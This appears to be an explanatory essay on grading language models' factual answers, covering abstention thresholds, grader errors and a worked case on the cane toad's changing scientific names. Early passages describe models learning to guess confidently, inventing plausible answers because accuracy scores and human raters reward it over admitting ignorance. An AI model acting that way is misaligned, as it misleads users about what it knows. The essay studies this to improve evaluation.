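The proof about declining shows what a model should do to maximise its score, not what training produces. Haas and colleagues tested models whose developers were presumably competing on many of the same rankings, yet o3 declined 0.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 66.1%. Accuracy scores may encourage guessing, but developers clearly still have a lot of freedom over how often their models decline.

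*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another source of pressure to guess, which is training on human ratings. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can get a higher rating by inventing something plausible than by admitting ignorance. New scoring rules for published tests would not change this. The objection weakens the case for new rules as a remedy more than the claim that models guess because guessing is rewarded.

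The threshold is also hard to choose. The paper accepts that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, which varies with the question, the application and the user. It argues that a somewhat arbitrary threshold is still fair to models that are told it in advance. Even so, a ranking at *t* = 0.9 may not help someone who wants a best guess about a little-known fact.

### Do models obey a stated threshold?

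An open rubric works only if models act on it. Kalai and colleagues tried one on four leading models. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below a model that declined every question.

Moon then ran a more detailed experiment on small open models, published in November 2026. It used 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned 1, declining earned *t* and a wrong answer earned 0, which gives the same threshold as a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 questions that the models declined.

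| Prompt | No scoring rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line strongly affected the models' behaviour, while the threshold had hardly any effect. Without the line, they declined slightly less often when the threshold was higher, although the rule called for declining more often. One model was inconsistent on 40% of the questions, declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one.

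With the line, the models already declined so often that they had little room to decline more. But four other models, which declined only 38–66% of the questions, also changed by at most 3.4 percentage points.

The models might have ignored the threshold because they lacked an accurate estimate of how likely they were to be right. To check, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked the model whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037.

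Two alternatives worked only partly. In one, a separate program asked the model whether its answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if that probability was below the threshold. The program answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 46% at *t* = 0.5 to 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it clearly outscored the "I abstain" line. But when Moon adjusted it on one set of questions and used it on a harder set, it scored worse than the line at 0.75. The other alternative was to train a model on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. That model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more.

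The models Moon tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the leading chatbots, which did respond to the threshold in the earlier test. But they show that frequent declining doesn't prove a model accounted for the penalty. Running the same questions at two or more thresholds would show whether the model is using the number or only reacting to the invitation to abstain.

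### When the grade is wrong

All these rules score a reply by its grade, even if the grade is wrong. If a grader marks a good reply incorrect, a penalty for incorrect answers lowers its score further, and on ambiguous and false-premise questions the penalised reply may be better than one marked correct.

Suppose two chatbots, the Explainer and the Decliner, take a test of 100 questions. Eighty questions are sound, and each chatbot gets 60 of these right, gets ten wrong and declines ten. Ten more are ambiguous, with two readings each but only one stored answer. The other ten have false premises that the question writer missed, so their stored answers are based on those premises.

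The Decliner replies "I don't know" to all 20 faulty questions. The Explainer handles them well:

- On each ambiguous question, it states which reading it has chosen and answers that reading correctly. It chooses the writer's reading five times, so the grader marks five replies correct and five incorrect.
- On each false-premise question, it explains what is false. The grader marks all ten replies incorrect because they contradict the stored answers. The grading prompt for SimpleQA Verified has a similar example, in which "Barack Obama does not have any children" is incorrect because the stored answer names two. That grade is right, but a grader that applies the same rule to a faulty question will reject a true correction.

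The table compares the Explainer's scores with those it would get if the grader accepted its good replies. The Decliner's scores are the same either way.

| Measure | Explainer, as graded | Explainer, graded fairly | Decliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65 | 80 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 80% | 60% |
| Attempted accuracy | 72.2% | 88.9% | 85.7% |
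| F1 | 68.4 | 84.2 | 70.6 |
| Net score, wrong answer costs 1 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Net score, wrong answer costs 3 | −10 | 50 | 30 |

The Explainer is more useful on the 20 faulty questions and equally good on the rest, so it should win, and it does on every measure when the grades are fair. Under the actual grades it wins only on accuracy, and the Decliner leads by 10 points when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and by 40 points when the penalty is 3.

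Misgrading does more damage as the penalty grows, because each misgraded reply loses the point it should have earned and also incurs the penalty *k*. The total loss is 1 + *k* points, which equals 1/(1 − *t*). This is two points at a threshold *t* of 0.5, four at 0.75 and ten at 0.9.

Misgrading also changes how confident a model must be for answering to raise its expected score. Suppose the grader rejects a share *e* of true replies and accepts no false ones, and the model cannot tell which questions are affected. Answering then raises the expected score only when *p*(1 − *e*) > *t*. If *e* is 10% and the stated threshold *t* is 0.75, *p* must exceed about 0.83. If *t* is 0.9, *p* would have to exceed 1, so the model gains nothing by answering even when it is certain.

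A less careful chatbot could score higher than both of these. If it had learned from the same mistaken sources as the question writer, it might accept the false premises, give the stored answers and earn full marks.

Changing the scoring rule would not correct the grades, so evaluators need to check them before applying a penalty. In this example, reviewing the Explainer's 25 replies marked incorrect would find all 15 grading mistakes. If a chatbot disputes a question's premise, evaluators should also check the replies marked correct on that question, since they may come from chatbots that accepted the premise.

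## A worked case: grading questions about a species renamed twice

An evaluator grading questions about the cane toad's names needs to know when each name appeared and who introduced it. The table is based on the toad's entry, *Rhinella marina (Linnaeus, 1758)*, in Amphibian Species of the World, an online catalogue at the American Museum of Natural History.

| Year | Name | Introduced by |
|---|---|---|
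| 1758 | *Rana marina* | Linnaeus |
| 1799 | *Bufo marinus* | Schneider |
| 2006 | *Chaunus marinus* | Frost and 18 colleagues |
| 2007 | *Rhinella marina* | Chaparro, Pramuk and Gluesenkamp |

The first word of each name is the genus, a group of related species. Only the ending of the second word changes, because it has to match the Latin gender of the genus. The Australian Faunal Directory's entry, *Species Rhinella marina (Linnaeus, 1758)*, lists the same papers as the sources of the 2006 and 2007 names.

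Zoologists have renamed the toad twice if the count starts from *Bufo marinus*, and three times if it starts from Linnaeus's original name. Someone who learned *Bufo marinus* from an old field guide and sees *Rhinella marina* on a museum label today will notice only one change.

The catalogue's list of names for the toad has 27 entries, including misspellings, varieties, and names zoologists gave to specimens that turned out to be the same species. Spix named the toad three times in one book in 1824. These are all taxonomic synonyms, but few people would call Spix's *Bufo lazarus* the toad's former name.

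### Why the genus changed

Zoologists generally want a genus to be monophyletic, meaning it contains an ancestor and all its descendants. *Evolution In The Genus Rhinella* (Pereyra, Blotto and colleagues, 2021) reports that the old genus *Bufo* was not monophyletic. It included toads from Africa, the Americas and Eurasia, some more closely related to toads outside the genus than to each other.

In 2006, Frost and colleagues divided *Bufo* into smaller genera and revived some old genus names for them. They put the cane toad in *Chaunus* and a group of toads around *Bufo margaritifer* in *Rhinella*. But they acknowledged that an earlier study had placed *Bufo margaritifer* inside *Chaunus*. Two more studies soon found the same. *Chaunus* was therefore incomplete without *Rhinella*, so Chaparro, Pramuk and Gluesenkamp merged the two in 2007 under the name *Rhinella*.

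Their paper was about a new tree-dwelling toad from Peru. It moved the cane toad to *Rhinella* only as part of *Chaunus*, which is presumably why the catalogue lists the paper as the source of the name *Rhinella marina* "by implication".

Other writers were slow to adopt the new name. Amphibian Species of the World's page on a close relative, *Rhinella horribilis (Wiegmann, 1833)*, cites a 2009 guide to North American frogs that used *Bufo marinus* and a 2011 book on Central American amphibians that used *Chaunus marinus*.

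### Why authorities still differ

Amphibian Species of the World's *What is the right name?* explains that authors often agree on a family tree but disagree about which names describe it best, so a name the catalogue lists as a synonym is not necessarily wrong.

Zoologists can repair a genus that leaves out some descendants of its common ancestor by splitting it or by enlarging it. Frost and colleagues split *Bufo*. Smith and Chiszar (2006) wanted to enlarge it and keep groups such as *Rhinella* as subgenera, so that North American species would not need new names. Fouquette and Dubois adopted a version of this in 2014 and called the cane toad *Bufo (Rhinella) marinus*. The subgenus in brackets is optional, so this can be shortened to the toad's earlier name, *Bufo marinus*.

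Amphibian Species of the World's *Bufonidae Gray, 1825* rejects this arrangement because a monophyletic *Bufo* that included *Rhinella* would also have to include every toad genus in the Old World. The Society for the Study of Amphibians and Reptiles (SSAR) makes a related objection in its *Common Names Checklist* (2022), warning of unstable names in many countries outside the United States and Canada. Both sides want stable names, but in different parts of the world.

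No rule decides between them. The international code for naming animals covers how zoologists form and publish names, but its first principle is that taxonomic judgment "must not be made subject to regulation or restraint". Pauly, Hillis and Cannatella (2009) point out in *Taxonomic Freedom and the Role of Official Lists of Species Names* that nobody has to adopt the newest name, but they complained that an official list can settle a dispute anyway. The list endorsed by three North American societies changed the names of 57 of 100 frogs and toads between its 2000 and 2008 editions. Of those changes, 43 followed recommendations by Frost and colleagues, and Frost was also the lead author of that part of the list. Pauly and colleagues considered the changes unnecessary and criticised the list for not discussing the alternatives. *The 9th edition of the Scientific and Standard English Names of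 Amphibians*, from SSAR, now promises to summarise disagreements.

Frost also curates Amphibian Species of the World, so an evaluator who checks *Rhinella marina* in both that catalogue and the North American list is not consulting two fully independent sources.

Other differences arise only because one source is out of date. Soares, Saraiva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring a Large Language Model for Transforming Taxonomic Data into OWL*, found that a Brazilian agricultural vocabulary listed *Prochilodus cearensis* as the preferred name for a fish. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database, lists that name as a synonym of *Prochilodus brevis*. They attribute the mismatch to the lack of an automatic check for outdated names. A grader who sees only the two names cannot tell whether one source is outdated or the two sources disagree.

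### One name, different animals

The same name can also cover different animals in different works. Until 2016, *Rhinella marina* included toads from Texas to the Amazon. Acevedo-Rincón, Lampo and Cipriani then separated the northern populations as *Rhinella horribilis*, which lives from southern Texas through Central America to Colombia and western Venezuela. The catalogue now lists records from western Ecuador and northwestern Peru under a third species, *Rhinella bella*.

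This changed the answers to questions that don't mention a renaming. The answer to "Is *Rhinella marina* native to the United States?" used to be "yes, in southern Texas". Under the current classification the answer is no, because the native Texan toads are *Rhinella horribilis* and people introduced *Rhinella marina* to Florida and Hawaii. The common name doesn't distinguish the two species, since English speakers call both cane toads.

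Franz, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reasoning over Taxonomic Change*, describe scientific names as underspecified for this reason. They label each use of a name with its source, using "sec." ("according to"). An expert then states whether two uses cover exactly the same animals, one includes the other, they overlap, or they have no animals in common. For instance, *Rhinella marina* according to a 2010 guide includes everything in *Rhinella marina* according to today's catalogue, plus the toads of Mexico and Central America.

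Franz and colleagues tried this on *Perelleschus*, a genus of weevils. Six classifications published between 1936 and 2013 contained 54 uses of names, and experts supplied 75 relations between those uses. Software checked the relations for contradictions and worked out the ones the experts had not stated. A short factual test doesn't need all of this, but it can use the same kind of label by asking for the name "according to" a particular source.

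### Tests that accept synonyms

Test makers who ask models to identify organisms already allow for some name changes. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bio-VQA, which has 1.86 million questions about pictures of living things. Its scoring accepts any synonym GBIF lists for a species, so both *Felis concolor* and *Puma concolor* are right for a cougar. The GBIF entry *Chaunus Wagler, 1828* places *Chaunus* within *Rhinella*, so a list from the same database should also connect the cane toad's names.

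Bio-VQA also measures how close a wrong name is, using this formula:

Similarity = 2 × depth of the smallest group containing both / (depth of the reply + depth of the reference answer)

Suppose phylum has depth 1 and species has depth 6. If the reference answer is *Rhinella marina*, then *Rhinella horribilis* shares its genus, at depth 5, and scores 10/12, or 0.83. The common European toad, *Bufo bufo*, shares only the family, at depth 4, and scores 8/12, or 0.67. Without the list of synonyms, a program could also give *Bufo marinus* 0.67, treating it as a different toad.

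The choice of database affects the questions too. GBIF reclassified Squamata, the group that contains lizards and snakes, from an order to a class in 2022 and left the order blank. Bio-VQA therefore asks about reptiles at seven levels of classification instead of eight.

*MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from more than 35,000 exchanges between members of the public and agricultural experts. An identification of a plant, pest or disease counts as correct if it matches the stored name, the scientific name or any of the common names. This rule would accept "cougar" for *Puma concolor*. It doesn't mention older scientific names, so the score for a reply that used one might depend on whether the language models grading the test recognised it.

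Old names need extra care when zoologists have since split the species. A question might show a toad photographed in Costa Rica whose standard name was once *Bufo marinus* and is now *Rhinella horribilis*. If a synonym list links *Bufo marinus* only to *Rhinella marina*, the grader will reject the older name. If the list links it to both species, the grader will accept a reply that doesn't distinguish them. That is reasonable when a user just wants to know what the animal is, but not when the question tests whether a model can tell the two species apart.

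Synonym lists work for "name this animal" because each synonym refers to the same species, but they fail when the question is about the names themselves. A grader that accepted every synonym would pass *Rhinella marina*, the cane toad's current name, as its former name, along with *Bufo lazarus*. The list also would not help grade a question about who changed the name or when.

### Four questions about the toad

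Each question in this table looks as if it has one short answer.

| Question | Problem | Answers to store |
|---|---|---|
| What is the scientific name of the cane toad? | It gives no date, authority or place. | In the current catalogue, *Rhinella marina*; before 2006, or according to Fouquette and Dubois, *Bufo marinus*; in Frost and colleagues' 2006 revision, *Chaunus marinus*; for toads native to Texas or Central America today, *Rhinella horribilis* |
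| What is the former scientific name of the cane toad? | It assumes that there is only one. | Immediately before the current name, *Chaunus marinus*; the name in use longest, *Bufo marinus*; the original name, *Rana marina* |
| In what year did zoologists rename *Bufo marinus*? | It doesn't say which new name. | To *Chaunus marinus*, 2006; to *Rhinella marina*, 2007 |
| Who renamed *Rhinella marina* to *Bufo marinus*? | It reverses the usual history. | *Bufo marinus* is the older name; Fouquette and Dubois returned the toad to *Bufo* in 2014 |

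The first question causes the least trouble, because a chatbot that answers *Rhinella marina* without explanation will rarely mislead anyone. Most people who ask it want the current name, and this one is right for the toads in Australia, which are probably the ones they have heard of.

The year of the change is also ambiguous, because Frost and colleagues proposed *Chaunus marinus* in 2006 and other people then decided whether to use it. A museum that kept *Bufo marinus* on its labels until 2010 could fairly say it renamed its toads that year. An evaluator who stores 2006 as the answer needs to ask when someone first proposed the change.

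The last question's premise has some basis, although it seems plainly false because the name *Bufo marinus* is 208 years older than *Rhinella marina*. Fouquette and Dubois put the toad back in *Bufo*, at least in their own checklist. *BUFONIDAE Gray 1825*, an entry on the toads of Honduras in the journal *Zootaxa*, notes that Pyron and Wiens had already placed *Rhinella* in *Bufo* in 2011. A reply that names either pair and explains what they did deserves credit, even if the question writer intended a trick.

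Adding a year to the question would make its premise false on every reasonable reading. "Who renamed *Rhinella marina* to *Bufo marinus* in 1799?" has no direct answer, because the name *Rhinella marina* did not yet exist. Schneider moved the toad from *Rana* to *Bufo* that year.

### Four replies about the former name

Suppose an evaluator asks four chatbots for the cane toad's former scientific name and stores *Bufo marinus* as the reference answer. The chatbots reply:

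- "*Bufo marinus*."
- "It has had more than one. It was *Bufo marinus* from 1799 to 2006, then *Chaunus marinus* until 2007."
- "*Chaunus marinus*. You can confirm this in Amphibian Species of the World."
- "I don't know."

The table shows how three methods would grade them. The simplest is a program that marks a reply right if it contains the reference answer and wrong if it doesn't. The fuller rubric gives separate grades for content, handling of the premise and expressed confidence.

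| Reply | Single reference answer | SimpleQA Verified's rules | Fuller rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bufo marinus* alone | Right | Correct | Content: right on one reading, not stated. Premise: not corrected. Confidence: no hedge. |
| Both names with dates | Right | Correct or not attempted | Content: right on two readings, with dates. Premise: corrected. Confidence: no hedge. |
| *Chaunus marinus* with advice to check | Wrong | Incorrect | Content: right on one reading, not stated. Premise: not corrected. Confidence: no hedge, but names a suitable source. |
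| "I don't know" | Wrong | Not attempted | Content: no answer. Premise: not corrected. Confidence: abstained. |

The two replies that give a single name are equally accurate, but both of the simpler methods give them opposite grades. If the evaluator had stored *Chaunus marinus* as the correct answer, the grades would be reversed. A penalty for wrong answers would widen the gap between their scores without making it more meaningful.

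The most informative reply has the least predictable grade under SimpleQA Verified's rules. A grader could treat *Chaunus marinus* as a true addition and mark the reply correct, or decide that the reply lists two candidates without choosing one and mark it as not attempted. The rules are designed for questions with one answer and don't cover replies that correctly point out that a question has more.

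Under the fuller rubric, the reply with both names is clearly the best. The *Chaunus marinus* reply is slightly better than the *Bufo marinus* one because it tells the user where to look. According to Amphibian Species of the World, searching its catalogue for a genus and species joined by "AND" brings up the current record that contains the old name, so a user who looked up *Chaunus marinus* this way would also find the other former names.

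### Building the fuller rubric

The evaluator first chooses an authority and a date, such as the catalogue Amphibian Species of the World at the end of 2023. This takes only a few words in the question or the instructions, plus a saved copy of the page. Without a date, the reference answer can become outdated. The catalogue's *Newly described species, changes, and additions, 2026* (2026) records that on 1 September it split the olm, a blind cave salamander, into nine species, only one of which is still called *Proteus anguinus*. On 20 November, it merged seven genera of Asian frogs into *Megophrys*. *Boulenophrys meihuamontis*, a species in one of those genera, had by then been in the catalogue for 47 days.

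If the evaluator grades by one authority, the test will measure agreement with that authority, and a model that follows Fouquette and Dubois will lose marks for a defensible choice. The evaluator can reduce this problem by telling the model which authority to follow.

The evaluator next has to list what each question presupposes and check it. For the question about who renamed *Rhinella marina*, that means checking whether anyone ever moved the toad in that direction. Finding Fouquette and Dubois requires reading the list of synonyms through to the last of its 27 entries. This might take ten minutes for a person who knows how to read such a list, and anyone who doesn't might miss the problem.

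The evaluator then stores an answer for each reasonable reading, so that graders can score each reply against the answer for the reading it uses. The work grows quickly if dates, authorities and places can vary independently, since three dates, two authorities and two places would give up to 12 combinations, although many would share an answer. It makes sense to keep only the readings a user might plausibly intend, which for the former-name question are probably the three in the table above and not *Bufo lazarus*. The list should also be dated and open to additions, since a chatbot may find a reading the evaluator overlooked.

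Graders can now assign three separate labels to every reply:

- Content is right on a stated reading, right on an unstated reading, wrong or absent.
- A false premise is corrected or not corrected. On a sound question, the grader records whether the reply wrongly objected to the premise.
- Confidence is unhedged, mildly hedged, strongly hedged or withheld, with a note on whether any advice to check names a suitable source.

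Separate labels prevent a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another. For example, the answer "It has had several names, including *Bufo lazarus* until 2006" corrects the premise but gets the history wrong. The confidence labels are useful only when the evaluator compares them with the content labels across many questions.

This step takes more work because each reply needs three labels instead of one. Ten models answering 1,000 questions would produce 10,000 replies, which need 30,000 labels. Language models can assign most of them, but the evaluator has to check each kind of label against human judgments, since a grader that recognises right names may still miss unstated readings. The evaluator also no longer has a single score, unless they choose weights to combine the three labels.

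Some replies will still be hard to grade. A chatbot may cite an authority that the evaluator didn't consider, or several chatbots may agree on an answer that isn't on the list. An expert should decide these cases and add any newly accepted answer to the list used for all chatbots. If 3% of the 10,000 replies are in dispute and each takes five minutes, the expert needs 25 hours. Grouping identical replies would reduce that time.

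The expert may also have taken a side. Frost and Pauly know far more about toad names than most evaluators, but they have argued in print about which names to use. On a contested point, it is better to ask two experts who disagree, and to accept both answers unless one can show that the other is factually wrong.

Finally, the evaluator reports results separately for clear, ambiguous and false-premise questions. This takes almost no extra work, but the smaller groups give less precise results. If only 50 questions have a false premise and a model handles 60% of them well, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 such questions and the same percentage, it would be about 3 points.

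### When to rewrite the question

For a test of memory, rewriting the question is usually better than applying the full rubric. The evaluator rewrites it once, and an ordinary grader can then mark every model's reply. Suppose rewriting takes 10 minutes, while the rubric takes 30 minutes to prepare and adds 1 minute per reply. With 20 models, the rubric would take 50 minutes per question.

| Original question | Rewritten question | Reference answer |
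|---|---|---|
| What is the scientific name of the cane toad? | What name did Amphibian Species of the World use at the end of 2023 for the cane toads in Australia? | *Rhinella marina* |
| What is the former scientific name of the cane toad? | According to Amphibian Species of the World, what was the cane toad's scientific name immediately before *Rhinella marina*? | *Chaunus marinus* |
| In what year did zoologists rename *Bufo marinus*? | In what year did Frost and colleagues propose moving *Bufo marinus* to another genus? | 2006 |
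| Who renamed *Rhinella marina* to *Bufo marinus*? | Who first moved Linnaeus's *Rana marina* to the genus *Bufo*? | Schneider |

The rewritten questions are clearer but not equivalent to the originals. The one about the former name reveals the current name, and the last one is about a different event.

Of the original questions, the one about the former name is especially worth keeping in a test of how well a chatbot serves its users. Pauly and colleagues point out that a new name separates a species from its earlier literature, which readers need the old name to find. Someone who searches only for *Chaunus marinus* will miss most of what zoologists wrote about the toad in the two centuries before 2006.
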